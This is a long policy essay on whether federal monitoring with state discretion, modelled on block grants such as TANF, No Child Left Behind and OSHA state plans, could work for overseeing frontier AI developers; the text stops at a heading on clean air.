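# Federal monitoring with state discretion: could a block-grant design work for AI safety?

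## What does it mean for the federal government to audit results while states choose the means?

New Federalism is a US policy, begun under President Richard Nixon and extended under Ronald Reagan, of returning decisions about public programmes from the federal government to the states. It usually works through block grants, fixed federal sums that states may spend with wide freedom on a broad purpose such as public health or help for poor families. The federal government sets the purpose and checks the results, and the states choose the means. Oversight of companies that build advanced AI could work the same way, with federal auditors checking the results and states deciding what the companies must do.

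The model has five parts: a federal goal, a fixed sum of money, state choice of means, federal monitoring, and a consequence for failure. Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), the grant that funds most state-run help for poor families with children, has all five. The Congressional Research Service's *The Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) Block Grant* lists the four goals Congress wrote into the law: helping needy families keep their children at home, ending parents' dependence on benefits through work and marriage, reducing pregnancies outside marriage, and encouraging two-parent families. The grant is about $16.5 billion a year, and the Congressional Budget Office's *Baseline Projections* (2026) show the same amount for every year to 2036, with no increase for inflation or growth in the number of poor families.

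Federal law requires states to penalise adults who refuse to work, and it puts a five-year limit on federally funded assistance. But as Falk (2025) explains in *Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) Block Grant*, each state decides how such requirements apply to individual families. Federal officials check the state's work participation rate, roughly the share of aided families in which an adult is working or preparing for work. A state that misses its target can lose part of its grant. Each state must also keep spending its own money, at a level of at least 75 per cent of what it spent in 1994, or 80 per cent if it has missed the work target. For every dollar it falls short, it loses a dollar of the next year's grant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Block Grants* (2022).

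A work participation rate is an odd thing to call a result, though, because a family counts towards it by taking part, whether or not that family is any less poor a year later. *Performance Measurement and Evaluation* (2011), a glossary from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, distinguishes three types of measure. Process measures cover the activities a programme carries out, including whether people followed the required procedures. Output measures count the products and services it delivers. Outcome measures track the benefit or harm that results.

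In a city's restaurant inspections, whether inspectors completed the full checklist is a question of process, the number of kitchens they visited is an output, and the number of diners who fell ill is the outcome. The outcome is the only one of these that diners care about, but it is also the hardest to use. Many people with food poisoning never report it, a hot summer can raise the figure even in a city with excellent inspectors, and the figure arrives only after diners have fallen ill. GAO distinguishes performance measurement, which continually checks whether a programme is meeting its targets, from impact evaluation, which estimates what would have happened without the programme. An auditor who intends to punish a state for bad results should have something close to an impact evaluation, but auditors usually have only a table of targets.

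### How the block grant came about

Before block grants, federal aid came mostly as categorical grants, each with a narrow purpose and its own detailed rules. Congress nearly tripled the number of federal grants, from 132 in 1960 to 387 in 1968, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Grants to State and Local Governments* (2025). States complained about the rigidity, and the paperwork could be excessive. According to Texas officials cited in GAO's *Block Grants* (1995), the state once had to submit 90 copies of five grant applications for work that a single preventive-health grant later covered.

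Congress created the first block grant in 1966, for health services. Three years later, Nixon (1969) named the policy in *Address to the Nation on Domestic Programs*, calling for a New Federalism that would reverse "a third of a century" of power flowing to Washington. His plan included revenue sharing, which would send a portion of federal income tax directly to the states "with a minimum of federal restrictions". Congress enacted revenue sharing in 1972. State governments received the money until 1980 and local governments until 1986, and they could spend it on almost anything.

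Nixon's larger 1971 plan to fold 129 programmes into six broad funds mostly failed because interest groups attached to the old programmes feared losing their funding. The effort still produced three block grants by early 1975, for job training, community development and social services.

In 1981 Reagan went further, asking Congress to merge about 85 categorical grants and cut their funding by a quarter. He argued that savings on administration would largely make up the loss. Congress created or revised nine block grants and cut the money by 12 per cent, about $1 billion. (GAO says "more than 50" old grants went into them, while the Congressional Research Service says 75 in one report and 77 in another.) The cut was uneven. Community services lost 30 per cent, while community development in small cities gained 10 per cent. Critics have suspected ever since that block grants are a way to cut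 spending without saying so, and since the mid-1990s many advocates have openly recommended them as a way to cap spending.

All these early versions provided for little federal auditing. Nixon's six funds would have come with few audit rules, and states would not have needed federal approval of their plans before receiving the money. The 1981 law barred federal agencies from imposing burdensome reporting and, for many of the grants, let each state design its own reports. Congress tried to combine state choice with federal auditing only later, after it found that it could not tell what the money was doing.

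The 1996 welfare law is the fullest attempt at this design. Under the previous program, Aid to Families with Dependent Children, federal spending rose and fell with the number of eligible families. The law replaced it with Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), which gives states a fixed sum and holds them to a work standard. The results of that standard have not been encouraging. Most federal aid never moved to block grants. In 2018 only 21 of 1,274 federal grants to state and local governments were block grants, and in 2022 block grants made up about 5 per cent of the money.

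### Arrangements that look like block grants

The Congressional Research Service sorts grants by how much say federal officials have over who gets the money, how freely the recipient can use it, and how many conditions are attached. Block grants fall between categorical grants and revenue sharing, but the boundaries are unclear because Congress keeps adding conditions to block grants and relaxing those on some categorical grants.

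People also confuse block grants with two mainly regulatory arrangements, state plans and federal floors. Under a state plan, a state runs its own regulatory programme in place of direct federal regulation, and a federal agency approves and monitors the programme. Workplace safety works this way in many states. State plans are a form of cooperative federalism, in which states carry out a programme within a framework of federal law. Under a federal floor, federal law sets a minimum, as it does for wages, and states may go above it but not below. Federal law displaces, or preempts, any state law that conflicts with the minimum.

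| Arrangement | What Washington provides | What the state decides | If the state falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical grant | Money for one narrow purpose | Little beyond whether to take part | It can lose the money |
| Block grant | A fixed sum for a broad purpose | Which activities to fund, and how | It can lose part of the money |
| General revenue sharing (1972–86) | A formula share of federal revenue | Nearly everything | Little, beyond basic reporting and accounting rules |
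| State plan | Permission to regulate, often with some funding | Its own rules and enforcement, within federal standards | The federal agency can take the job back |
| Federal floor | A minimum standard | Whether to demand more | The federal minimum applies anyway |

The right-hand column matters most for AI. Under a block grant the federal government can withdraw only its money, but under a state plan it can end the state's role and regulate the companies itself. That threat is much stronger, but it is credible only if federal rules and inspectors are ready to take over.

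### The states as laboratories

The best-known argument for letting states choose is that they can try different things and learn from one another. It goes back to a dispute over a 1925 Oklahoma law that required a licence to make and sell ice. Ernest Liebmann, who had no licence, challenged the law, and the Supreme Court sided with him in 1932, as Teaching American History's *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* recounts.

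Justice Louis Brandeis dissented in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*. The country was deep in the Depression, and some businessmen wanted similar licences to keep new competitors out of industries that already produced too much. Brandeis did not claim to know whether that would help, and he conceded that the remedy "might bring evils worse than the present disease". But he argued that science and invention had advanced by trial and error, and that judges who struck down unfamiliar economic laws would prevent government from learning the same way. Under the federal system, he wrote, "a single courageous State may, if its citizens choose, serve as a laboratory", and do so "without risk to the rest of the country".

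Brandeis was asking judges to leave a state's own law alone, not discussing federal grants or audits, so the passage supports New Federalism only if two further conditions hold. The first is that the experiment's effects stay inside the state. Ice met this condition about as well as any product could. Brandeis pointed out that ice made at a distance could not compete with a local plant, so a bad ice law in Oklahoma would mostly hurt Oklahomans. AI does not meet the condition as well, because a model trained in one state can be in use in all the others the same day.

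States also have to report results in a form that can be compared. After 1981 each state reported on its block grants in its own way, and GAO found that Congress had trouble comparing states, even after they began voluntary efforts to collect uniform data. Without comparable data, states will not learn much from each other either. I think many defenders of federal monitoring would agree that the need for comparable data is a better argument for it than catching states that misspend money.

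### What there is to oversee in AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the few. Laws usually define these developers by the computing power they use in training. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

Catastrophic risk is the danger that such a model contributes to very large-scale harm. California's definition sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The causes it lists include a model helping someone make a biological weapon and a model escaping its developer's control.

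Most of the oversight relies on two kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's own written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. An incident report is a notice to a government that something serious has happened, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over it. Statutes tend to call these events "critical safety incidents", though each defines them a little differently. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models and develops standards, so it is the natural candidate for federal auditor, although its standards are voluntary.

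This design is hard to apply to AI safety through a block grant. Block grants mostly pay states to deliver services such as job training, child care, clinics and help with heating bills. The state is responsible for those services, so it makes sense to measure them and cut the state's money if they are poor. In AI safety, companies do the work, and the state's part would be to make rules for them, inspect them and punish violations. That depends far more on legal authority and expert staff than on the size of a budget. A state could spend its grant well and still have a developer release a dangerous model, while a state with no frontier developers could do nothing and report a perfect record.

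In 1981, David Walker, an official of a federal advisory commission on intergovernmental relations, gave Congress a test for when block grants make sense, and the Congressional Research Service reproduces it. Under the test, the federal government should want to add to services that states and localities traditionally provide, and national and local goals should agree. The aim should be a minimum level of service across the country, and Washington should be satisfied that the states know best how to set lesser priorities and run the programme. AI oversight fails the first condition because no state has traditionally provided it, and whether it meets the last is much disputed.

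In the 13 states that GAO studied, the 1981 switch to block grants went smoothly where the states already ran the programmes. It went less well for home energy aid and community services, where the federal government had paid for nearly everything or had bypassed the states to deal with local providers. Frontier AI looks more like those two areas, because CAISI already works directly with developers.

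The penalty for missing a target is also a problem. When the federal government cuts a welfare grant, the loss at least falls on the state government that missed the target. If it cut a grant for AI oversight, the state would have fewer inspectors and the developer would carry on as before.

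## How well has outcome monitoring worked in block grants and schools?

### The grants of 1981

Reagan had argued that states could absorb smaller grants by spending less on administration. State officials told GAO that they had become more efficient, but GAO could not determine how much, if anything, they had saved, because states defined administrative costs differently and no one had a full record of what the old programmes had cost to run.

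The 13 states that GAO visited coped with the 12 per cent cut reasonably well at first. They spent money left over from the old grants and put more of their own money into health and social services. They moved about $125 million between block grants in 1982 and 1983, 90 per cent of it from home energy aid to social services. The Congressional Research Service cites a study of the Reagan grants that found no shift away from the poor, although critics of block grants say that states will use their freedom to neglect them.

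Congress knew much less about what the services achieved. In 1984 it passed the Single Audit Act, which replaced separate audits of each grant with one audit of the whole state or local body. GAO credits the act with improving bookkeeping. But auditors mostly checked accounts and financial controls, and they had 13 months to report, which many programme managers found too late to be useful.

Congress went back to controlling how states spent the money, and GAO suspects that the lack of good evidence about results was part of the reason. Between 1983 and 1991, Congress added or changed spending rules 58 times in nine block grants, setting a minimum share for some purposes or a maximum for others. This should worry anyone who wants states to have lasting freedom over AI oversight, because Congress took away some of the states' freedom before anyone could show whether they had used it badly.

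The information had not improved much by 2008. By then the George W. Bush administration had rated 1,015 federal programmes with its Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART), a set of questionnaires about each programme's purpose, planning, management and results, with results counting for half of the score. Of the seven types of programme, block and formula grants had the lowest average score. The raters judged 5 per cent of these grants ineffective, about twice the share for all programmes. They rated another 30 per cent "results not demonstrated", against 17 per cent of all programmes.

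These ratings are weak evidence that block grants work badly. When 50 states spend a grant on 50 different mixes of services, there may be no single result to demonstrate. The Congressional Research Service quotes the public administration scholar Beryl Radin, who objected that PART pushed agencies towards single goals when many programmes have several, some of which conflict. Bush kept proposing new block grants despite the ratings, which the Obama administration stopped using. But the ratings suggest that for nearly a third of these grants, federal officials had no sound basis for rewarding or penalising anyone.

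### The fixed sum and the work target

The 1996 welfare law gave federal officials a number to check and a penalty to enforce it. The law also fixed the TANF grant in dollars, and Falk calculates that inflation has halved the grant's purchasing power since 1995. Each state's share still depends on what it spent in the early 1990s. In 2024 the grant came to $4,420 for each poor child in Vermont and $358 in Texas.

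Because the federal grant is fixed, a state that cuts its welfare caseload keeps the money and can spend it on something else. So states had a reason to cut their caseloads before federal officials measured anything.

The work target is demanding on paper. A state must have 50 per cent of its aided families, and 90 per cent of the two-parent families among them, "engaged in work". To count, a single parent with a child under six must average 20 hours a week in a job or an approved activity such as job search, and most other single parents must average 30. The Congressional Budget Office predicted in 1996 that states would miss the targets and take the penalties.

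Nearly all states met their targets, mostly because of a provision called the caseload reduction credit. The credit lowers a state's target by one percentage point for every 1 per cent its caseload has fallen since a base year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Work Requirements* (2026).

Suppose a state has 10,000 families on its rolls in the base year, and 600 of them have a parent in work. Its work rate is 6 per cent, and its target is 50 per cent. Over the next few years the caseload falls by 40 per cent to 6,000, so the state earns a 40-point credit. This lowers its target to 10 per cent, or 600 families. If the same 600 working families are still on the rolls, the state passes without having placed one more parent in a job. It gets the same credit whether or not the 4,000 families who left found work.

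In 2023 the credit cut the target to zero in 38 states, Guam, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. Every state met its target for all families that year, including Florida, where fewer than 3 per cent of the families in the calculation were working enough to count. The Congressional Research Service's figures for five states show how far below the nominal 50 per cent most states' targets were.

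| State, 2023 | Credit, in points | Target after credit | Families counted as working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 50.0 | 0% | 2.6% |
| Connecticut | 50.0 | 0% | 3.7% |
| Minnesota | 48.9 | 1.1% | 21.7% |
| California | 38.6 | 11.4% | 46.7% |
| Oregon | 0 | 50% | 57.0% |

Oregon and four other states earned no credit and still met the full target. But the Administration for Children and Families, the federal agency that runs TANF, estimates that only seven states would have reached 50 per cent in 2024 without the credit. Congress has twice moved the base year forward, from 1995 to 2005 and then to 2015, to stop states from claiming credit for old reductions. The second change took effect for 2026, but the agency still expects 37 states to have a target of zero, according to *TANF and Work* (2026), its July brief on the credit.

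States also found other ways to pass. Federal rules let a state earn extra credit by spending more of its own money than the law requires, and states could do this by relabelling existing spending. The agency attributes most of the rise in reported state spending, from $11.4 billion in 2005 to $22 billion in 2025, to this practice. Some states moved two-parent families into separate programmes outside the calculation, which let them avoid the 90 per cent target.

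Other states began sending payments, in one case as small as $1, to working parents who received food aid, so that these parents would count as working welfare recipients. California's version paid $10. When it began to affect the figures in 2015, the national share of adult recipients in work jumped to 38 per cent, from 20 to 25 per cent in earlier years. Congress has since required that a family receive at least $35 a month to count, and in April the agency's *Work Participation Rate Calculation Changes* (2026) proposed adding that requirement to its regulations. The agency found that in 2024, after nearly three decades of the work target, only 8 per cent of TANF families had someone working enough hours to count. Including the families on token payments raises the figure to 19 per cent, according to its June brief, also called *TANF and Work* (2026).

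In justifying the credit, a House committee dismissed work participation rates as mostly a "process" measurement and called the fall in welfare dependency "a true outcome". Caseloads do describe families rather than paperwork, but they fall both when parents find good jobs and when eligible families stop applying or a state turns them away. According to an earlier Congressional Research Service summary, most of the decline after 1994 came from a drop in the share of eligible families getting help. About 79 per cent of eligible people received cash aid in 1994, and about 27 per cent did by 2017.

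A similar mistake would be easy to make with AI. If federal auditors judged a state by the number of serious incidents at the developers it oversees, the state could improve its record by driving developers out of the state or by defining fewer companies as developers.

The penalties have been small too. A state that misses its work target can lose 5 per cent of its grant in the first year and up to 21 per cent after repeated failures, but it can avoid the penalty by showing reasonable cause or by carrying out a plan to comply. According to Falk's figures, penalties of all kinds totalled about $2.4 million in 2024, out of a grant of more than $16 billion.

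### Where the money went

In 1995, 71 per cent of spending in the programmes that became TANF went on assistance, which mostly means cash for poor families. By 2024 the share had fallen to 24 per cent. According to the Administration for Children and Families' *TANF and MOE Spending and Transfers by Activity, FY 2024* (2026), basic assistance took 21.8 per cent of that year's $37.5 billion in federal and state money, child care 17 per cent, and work, education and training 7.7 per cent. In 33 states these three uses together came to less than half of the total.

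It is harder to say whether this was a failure. The agency calls it "mission creep", but the law allows states to pay for pre-school classes, tax credits for working families and services for children at risk of abuse. Some of this spending may do more good than cash aid would have. Block grants are meant to let states make such choices, and a federal official's dislike of the result does not show that it was worse for families.

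Nobody can show that this spending was better, either, because federal law sets no performance measures for TANF spending other than assistance. States do not have to report how many families they serve with this federal money. The Congressional Research Service's *PRWORA at 30* (2026), a review of the welfare law, mentions college scholarships for middle- and high-income people without children among the likely uses. The law also forbids federal officials to regulate states' conduct under TANF except where it expressly allows them to, so the agency cannot close most of these gaps by itself.

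The federal government also has trouble getting the little information it asks for. In *Temporary Assistance for Needy Families* (2024), GAO looked at 31 states that had to explain some of their spending and found the explanations missing or incomplete for seven. Unspent federal funds more than doubled between 2015 and 2022, to $9 billion. As of April 2025, all 13 of GAO's recommendations to the Department of Health and Human Services for better oversight of TANF were still open.

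So the audit covers less than a quarter of the programme's money, and even there, meeting the target often means little. In one respect this is worse than having no audit, because a member of Congress who saw that every state had met its work target in 2023 might reasonably have concluded that the programme was working.

### The case for the 1996 law

Defenders of the law can point to large changes in the direction they wanted. The number of families on cash assistance fell from 5.1 million in March 1994 to fewer than 924,000 in December 2025. Employment among single mothers is close to its historical high, and teenage birth rates are at their lowest on record. The Administration for Children and Families calls the 50 per cent target "largely fictional", but it still thinks that the caseload credit rewards states for the right thing and that the problem is the loopholes.

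But it is very hard to know how much of this the law caused. Caseloads peaked more than two years before President Bill Clinton signed it in August 1996. In 1990 Congress had expanded the earned income tax credit, which tops up low wages. It had also begun requiring states to extend public health insurance to all poor children, so that mothers who left welfare for work would not lose their children's cover. The early 1990s recession had ended, and the job market was very strong in the late 1990s. The law also took effect in every state at nearly the same time, so there was no group of states without it for comparison.

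The best evidence comes from experiments that states ran under the old system. From the 1980s, federal officials waived some welfare rules so that states could try their own programmes, and researchers compared recipients who had to take part in job search or training with others who did not. The mandates raised employment and reduced the number of people on benefits, although most of the employment gains came early and faded. On average, people earned more but lost about as much in benefits, so their incomes stayed about the same. Incomes rose, at least for a few years, where states with a mandate also let parents keep part of their benefits after they found work.

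Those findings support the defenders' claim that work requirements can get more people into jobs, but they do not show that TANF did so. The experiments tested the effect of requiring recipients to take part in funded services, whereas TANF let states meet its requirements by shrinking their rolls. In every year of TANF data since 2000, no more than 30 per cent of the adults on aid without regular jobs took part in work preparation.

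Of the cases here, the experiments also come closest to Brandeis's idea of states as laboratories. States chose their own methods, and other states could learn from the results because researchers had a comparison group. TANF gave states more freedom but did not require them to test the policies they chose.

### The outcome pilots

In the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023, Congress finally moved towards measuring what happens to people after they leave welfare. Since October 2024 every state has had to report whether former recipients have jobs and how much they earn. The act also lets up to five states replace the work target with negotiated targets for employment, earnings and other signs of family well-being.

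Twenty-two states and Puerto Rico applied for the welfare pilot projects. Shortly after the 2024 election, the Biden administration picked California, Kentucky, Maine, Minnesota and Ohio. The Trump administration cancelled the selection in March 2025, and in *Welfare Pilot Projects to Start Anew* the Administration for Children and Families argued that the Biden administration should have left the decision to its successor. In September 2025 it chose Ohio again, along with Arizona, Iowa, Nebraska and Virginia.

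According to the Arizona Department of Economic Security's *Arizona to Spearhead Workforce Pilot for TANF Participants* (2025), the new pilots run for six years from October 2025. States were to spend the first year gathering baseline data and negotiating their targets. On that schedule, the first year of measured performance began in October 2026, and it will be some time before anyone knows whether the new measures work better.

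Even then, the answer may be unclear, because the states volunteered and are trying different things. Arizona, for example, plans to put recipients in direct contact with employers who have vacancies, according to the Administration for Children and Families' *TANF Work Outcomes and Pilots* (2024). In a 2026 request for permission to collect data, the agency described studies of how states carry out the pilots and what happens to participants. Such studies can show that more people found jobs in Arizona, but without a comparison group they cannot show whether the pilot or a stronger state economy was responsible.

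The Congressional Research Service also warns that states may distort outcome measures as they did the old work target. A state that wants good employment figures for people leaving welfare could concentrate on those who would have found jobs anyway. Because its grant would stay fixed, it would also still save money by having fewer families on the rolls. A bill before Congress would nonetheless replace the work target with employment outcomes in every state, without waiting for the pilots to finish.

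### No Child Left Behind

The No Child Left Behind Act, which George W. Bush signed in January 2002, attached detailed conditions to federal money for schools with many poor pupils. It was therefore not a block grant, but it divided the work between Washington and the states in a similar way. Every state had to test children in reading and maths each year from grade 3 to grade 8, and once in high school. The states chose the tests and decided what score counted as "proficient". Federal law set the goal that every child would be proficient by 2014 and prescribed what should happen to schools that fell behind. A school that missed its targets for two years running had to offer pupils a transfer, and it faced more serious consequences if it kept missing them.

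This arrangement punished states for having high standards. If two states had equally capable pupils, the one with the higher pass mark would have more failing schools. A state could improve its results by teaching children better, which is slow and uncertain, or by lowering the mark. A state that wrote its own safety tests for AI models and chose its own pass mark would be similarly tempted to lower it.

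Federal officials could not have told the difference if they had only had the states' own results. But they also had the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to a sample of children in every state. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), the Education Department's statistics agency, used NAEP to compare the states' pass marks in a series of studies called *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto NAEP Scales*.

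If 80 per cent of a state's fourth-graders pass the state test, NCES finds the NAEP score that 80 per cent of the state's fourth-graders reach. That score is the state's pass mark on the national scale. If it is low, the state's test is easy to pass.

States' pass marks varied widely, and many were low. In the study of 2009 results, 35 of 50 states set their pass mark for fourth-grade reading below the score that NAEP calls "Basic", and none set it as high as the score NAEP calls "Proficient". Much of the variation in states' pass rates came from where they had set the mark, so a parent comparing two states' published results could easily have misjudged which had the better schools.

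It is less clear that the law caused states to lower their standards. Many had chosen their tests before it passed, and some had intended "proficient" to mean adequate performance, a less demanding standard than NAEP's. Among states that substantially changed their tests, more lowered their standards than raised them between 2005 and 2007, but most raised them between 2007 and 2009. NAEP also covers somewhat different material from the state tests, so NCES's conversion is approximate.

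NAEP was useful because the states could not change its questions or scoring. It also helped that the law attached no penalty to the scores, though it required states that took the money to take part. Schools had little reason to coach children for a test that only a sample of them would take. If Congress had used NAEP to decide which schools to punish, the scores might have become less trustworthy.

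The national test also let researchers estimate the law's effect. In *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (2011), the economists Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob compared states where the law first introduced school accountability with states that already had a similar system. They estimated that by 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade maths scores on NAEP by about 0.23 standard deviations, a substantial gain for an education policy. They also found some improvement in eighth-grade maths, mainly among low-achieving pupils, but none in fourth-grade reading. This evidence is better than any available for TANF's work target, and it suggests that federal pressure can improve results even when states control the official measure. The comparison depends on the two groups of states having been on similar paths before the law.

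By 2012 it was obvious that schools would not reach 100 per cent proficiency, and the Obama administration was excusing states from parts of the law. Congress replaced it in 2015 with the Every Student Succeeds Act, which lets states decide how to deal with most struggling schools. States must still test children every year and take part in NAEP.

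## What happens when states regulate companies under federal oversight?

Workplace safety, air pollution and drinking water are closer to the AI case than welfare and schools are, because states oversee other organisations there, many of them private companies, and a federal agency checks the states' work. Congress used the same basic offer in all three fields, which lawyers call conditional preemption. A state may regulate if it meets federal standards, and a federal agency can displace it if it does not. (Congress can make this offer because it has the power to regulate these fields itself.)

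### How a state takes over workplace safety

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to write safety rules for employers and inspect workplaces. The act also lets states do this themselves under a state plan. Twenty-one states have plans that cover both private companies and public bodies (Cohn and Mast, 2025, *Workplace health and safety standards*). Six more have plans that cover only state and local government workers and leave private companies to OSHA.

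OSHA approves a state's plan in stages. The state submits its safety laws, rules and staffing plans, and OSHA grants initial approval if they look adequate. The state has three years to put everything in place, during which federal inspectors can still enforce the law alongside state ones. Once the state has run the complete programme for at least a year, OSHA can grant final approval and give up its own enforcement powers over the workplaces the plan covers. The federal government pays up to half the cost.

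A state plan must be "at least as effective" as the federal programme. Most states meet this test by copying federal rules, but they can go further. California, Maryland and Oregon have workplace rules on extreme heat, and California, Oregon and Washington have them on wildfire smoke. OSHA had no standard for either hazard when Cohn and Mast wrote. States without a plan have less freedom, because federal law overrides their rules on any private-sector hazard that OSHA already regulates. So a state that adopts a plan gains money and also legal power, and a block grant does not offer that power.

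OSHA publishes an evaluation of every state plan each year and examines a sample of the state's case files every second year. It checks things like how quickly inspectors respond to complaints, how many inspections they carry out, how many serious violations they find and how large the fines are. GAO calls these measures of process and output. The Labor Department's inspector general concluded in a 2011 audit that OSHA had not determined whether state programmes were at least as effective as its own, partly because OSHA had no good measure of how effective its own programme was.

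States have fallen short even on requirements that are easy to measure. Congress required OSHA to raise its penalties in 2016, and state plans must set maximum penalties at least as high as OSHA's. Cohn and Mast name Kentucky as one of several states that had still not complied nine years later. In 2024, the average penalty for a serious violation was $4,083 under OSHA and $2,580 under state plans.

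### Are workers less safe under state inspectors?

Opponents of devolution would predict low fines. They expect states to be lenient with local employers because those employers have influence or the state fears losing them to a neighbouring state. Supporters reply that state officials know local conditions better and can use their time more effectively. The legal scholar Alison Morantz, in *Has Devolution Injured American Workers?*, tested these predictions on the construction industry, where similar rules apply nearly everywhere but state inspectors enforce them in some states and federal inspectors in others.

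Morantz used inspection records for large construction firms from 1987 to 1993, a federal survey of injuries at firms of all sizes from 1987 to 1998, and a census of workplace deaths from 1992 to 1998. The averages below are not adjusted for differences between the states.

| Construction | Federal enforcement | State enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection in a year (large firms) | 35% | 42% |
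| Serious violations cited per inspection | 1.02 | 0.46 |
| Fines collected per worker per inspection, in 1987 dollars | $70.80 | $20.18 |
| Injuries causing lost or restricted work, per 100,000 hours | 2.74 | 3.28 |
| Deaths per 100,000 workers | 17.9 | 15.1 |

State inspectors visited more often than federal inspectors but cited and fined much less. This could partly be because the firms they visited were safer, so Morantz compared firms with similar violations and inspection histories. State inspectors were still less likely to collect a fine, and their fines were smaller.

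The results for safety itself were mixed. Morantz estimated that under state enforcement, injuries serious enough to affect work were about 7 to 15 per cent more frequent, while deaths were about 11 to 18 per cent less frequent, after adjusting for the type of construction, injury compensation rules and other differences. The estimate for injuries shrank as Morantz added controls, and there was no clear difference in injuries among firms with 40 or more employees. The estimate for deaths was firmest when Morantz left out vehicle accidents, many of which have little to do with conditions on a building site.

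An earlier study, Bradbury's *Regulatory Federalism and Workplace Safety* (2006), also found fewer workplace deaths between 1981 and 1995 in states that ran their own programmes. Morantz used a more complete count of deaths, so the agreement between the two studies adds some support to the finding.

Morantz offered two explanations for the conflict between the injury and death results. State inspectors, with their repeated visits and lighter fines, might be better at preventing fatal accidents and worse at preventing minor ones. Or employers under federal enforcement might report fewer injuries because they expect a high count to bring inspectors and heavy fines.

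Later evidence favours the view that the injury figures are unreliable. The economists Mendeloff and Gray (2020), in *Measuring Workplace Risks across States*, compared construction in 24 states from 1996 to 2014 and found that states with more reported injuries tended to have fewer deaths (a correlation of −0.37). Georgia's employers reported injuries at half the rate of Wisconsin's, but Georgia's death rate was 2.5 times as high. If injuries and deaths had different causes, that could explain why the two rates were unrelated, but it would not easily explain why they moved in opposite directions. Mendeloff and Gray think that employers who suppress injury reports also tend to care less about safety. State law also matters, as reported injury rates are 30 to 40 per cent lower where injured workers must wait seven days for compensation than where they wait three.

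In 1999, OSHA's supporters wanted to require every firm to have a safety programme. Opponents pointed out that California, Oregon and Washington already required one and had more lost-workday injuries than average. But all three states had death rates well below average, which suggests that they were reporting injuries more fully. A federal auditor who ranked states by reported injuries would have made the same mistake as the opponents, and one who counted the incidents that AI developers report could easily repeat it.

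Deaths are harder to hide than injuries, so they are a better measure of safety, and they provide no evidence that state enforcement leads to more deaths. It is less clear that state enforcement prevents deaths, because states chose whether to have a plan, and those that did may have been safer for other reasons. Morantz interviewed state officials and found no sign that injury rates had influenced the choice, but there are no good state figures from before the 1970s to check this.

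Gray and Mendeloff's 2026 paper, *Do Variations in State Consultation Programs Affect Construction Fatality Rates?*, looked at one thing that states may do better. Every state offers free safety visits to employers who ask for them, and the consultants identify hazards without issuing fines. From 2016 to 2022, the 21 states with full plans carried out 72 per cent of the construction visits, although they had only 43 per cent of the workers. States with more visits had fewer deaths, and the average rate of visits was associated with a death rate about 8 per cent lower. In states with their own plans, the link held when the researchers compared each state with itself over time.

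This conflicts with Morantz, who found more deaths where there were more consultations. The most likely reason is that a run of deaths can lead worried employers to ask for consultations, which makes the consultations look harmful. Gray and Mendeloff avoided this problem by comparing deaths with consultations from two years earlier. But consultations cannot explain the lower death rate that Morantz found in the 1990s, because the two groups of states had nearly the same average rate of consultations then.

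### Arizona and the threat to take the job back

OSHA has challenged Arizona's workplace safety plan twice. One dispute was over fall protection, which federal rules generally require for builders working six feet or more above the ground. Arizona had set the height at 15 feet for much residential work, and in 2014 OSHA proposed to reject that rule and reconsider its approval of the plan. Arizona returned to the federal standard, but OSHA did not formally close the matter until July 2019, when it issued the withdrawal notice *Arizona State Plan for Occupational Safety and Health* (2019).

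The second case began in April 2022, when OSHA accused Arizona of "nearly a decade-long pattern" of failing to keep up with federal standards, according to *Federal OSHA to Leave Arizona State Plan in Place* (2023) from AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists. OSHA said that Arizona's penalties were too low, that it had not adopted several federal rules and inspection programmes, and that it had refused to adopt an emergency standard protecting health workers from COVID-19. OSHA proposed to revoke the plan's final approval, which would have returned it to initial approval and let federal inspectors work in Arizona alongside the state's own, according to EHS Daily Advisor's *OSHA Proposes Revoking Arizona's State Plan*. The state commission in charge called this "a serious overreaction", according to Insurance Journal's *Department of Labor Eyeing Arizona OSHA Plan After 'Pattern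 of Failures'* (2022).

Arizona then did most of what OSHA wanted. It adopted three overdue rules, including ones on beryllium and cranes, and raised its minimum penalties. The legislature passed one law tying future penalties to the federal ones and another allowing the state to adopt emergency standards. *Arizona State Plan for Occupational Safety and Health; Proposed Reconsideration and Revocation* (2023) explains that OSHA postponed its hearing, took more comments and dropped the proposed revocation in February 2023.

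The threat worked, but slowly and on a narrow set of demands. By the time OSHA acted, it had withdrawn most of the COVID-19 standard that Arizona had refused to adopt, and the state adopted only the record-keeping parts. OSHA's demands all concerned rules, penalties and paperwork. The process did not require OSHA to show that Arizona's workers were in more danger than workers elsewhere, or the state to show that they had become safer.

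Few states have switched between federal and state enforcement since the 1970s. In 1991 a fire at a chicken-processing plant in North Carolina killed 25 workers. OSHA sent its own inspectors to work alongside the state's, but did not end the state's programme. OSHA was satisfied with the state's promised improvements by June 1992, but kept its power to enforce there until 1995.

Federal agencies show this restraint mainly because an agency that removes a state has to do the state's work. Under a state plan, the federal government pays at most half the cost. If it takes over, it pays for everything and has to find inspectors, who are already in short supply. Federal and state agencies together have fewer than 2,000 inspectors for 161 million workers, and Cohn and Mast report that visiting every workplace once would take 185 years. A state can even use this against the federal government. In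 1987 California's governor set out to end the state's plan and leave the work to OSHA, although the state restored the plan's funding within two years.

State officials know as well as federal ones do that the federal government is unlikely to replace a whole state agency, so a state that falls somewhat short can reasonably expect to keep its programme. A threat to return federal inspectors to one part of the state's work is more believable. OSHA could have done something like this in Arizona, because moving the state back to initial approval would have left its own inspectors in place.

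### Clean air and the measured limit

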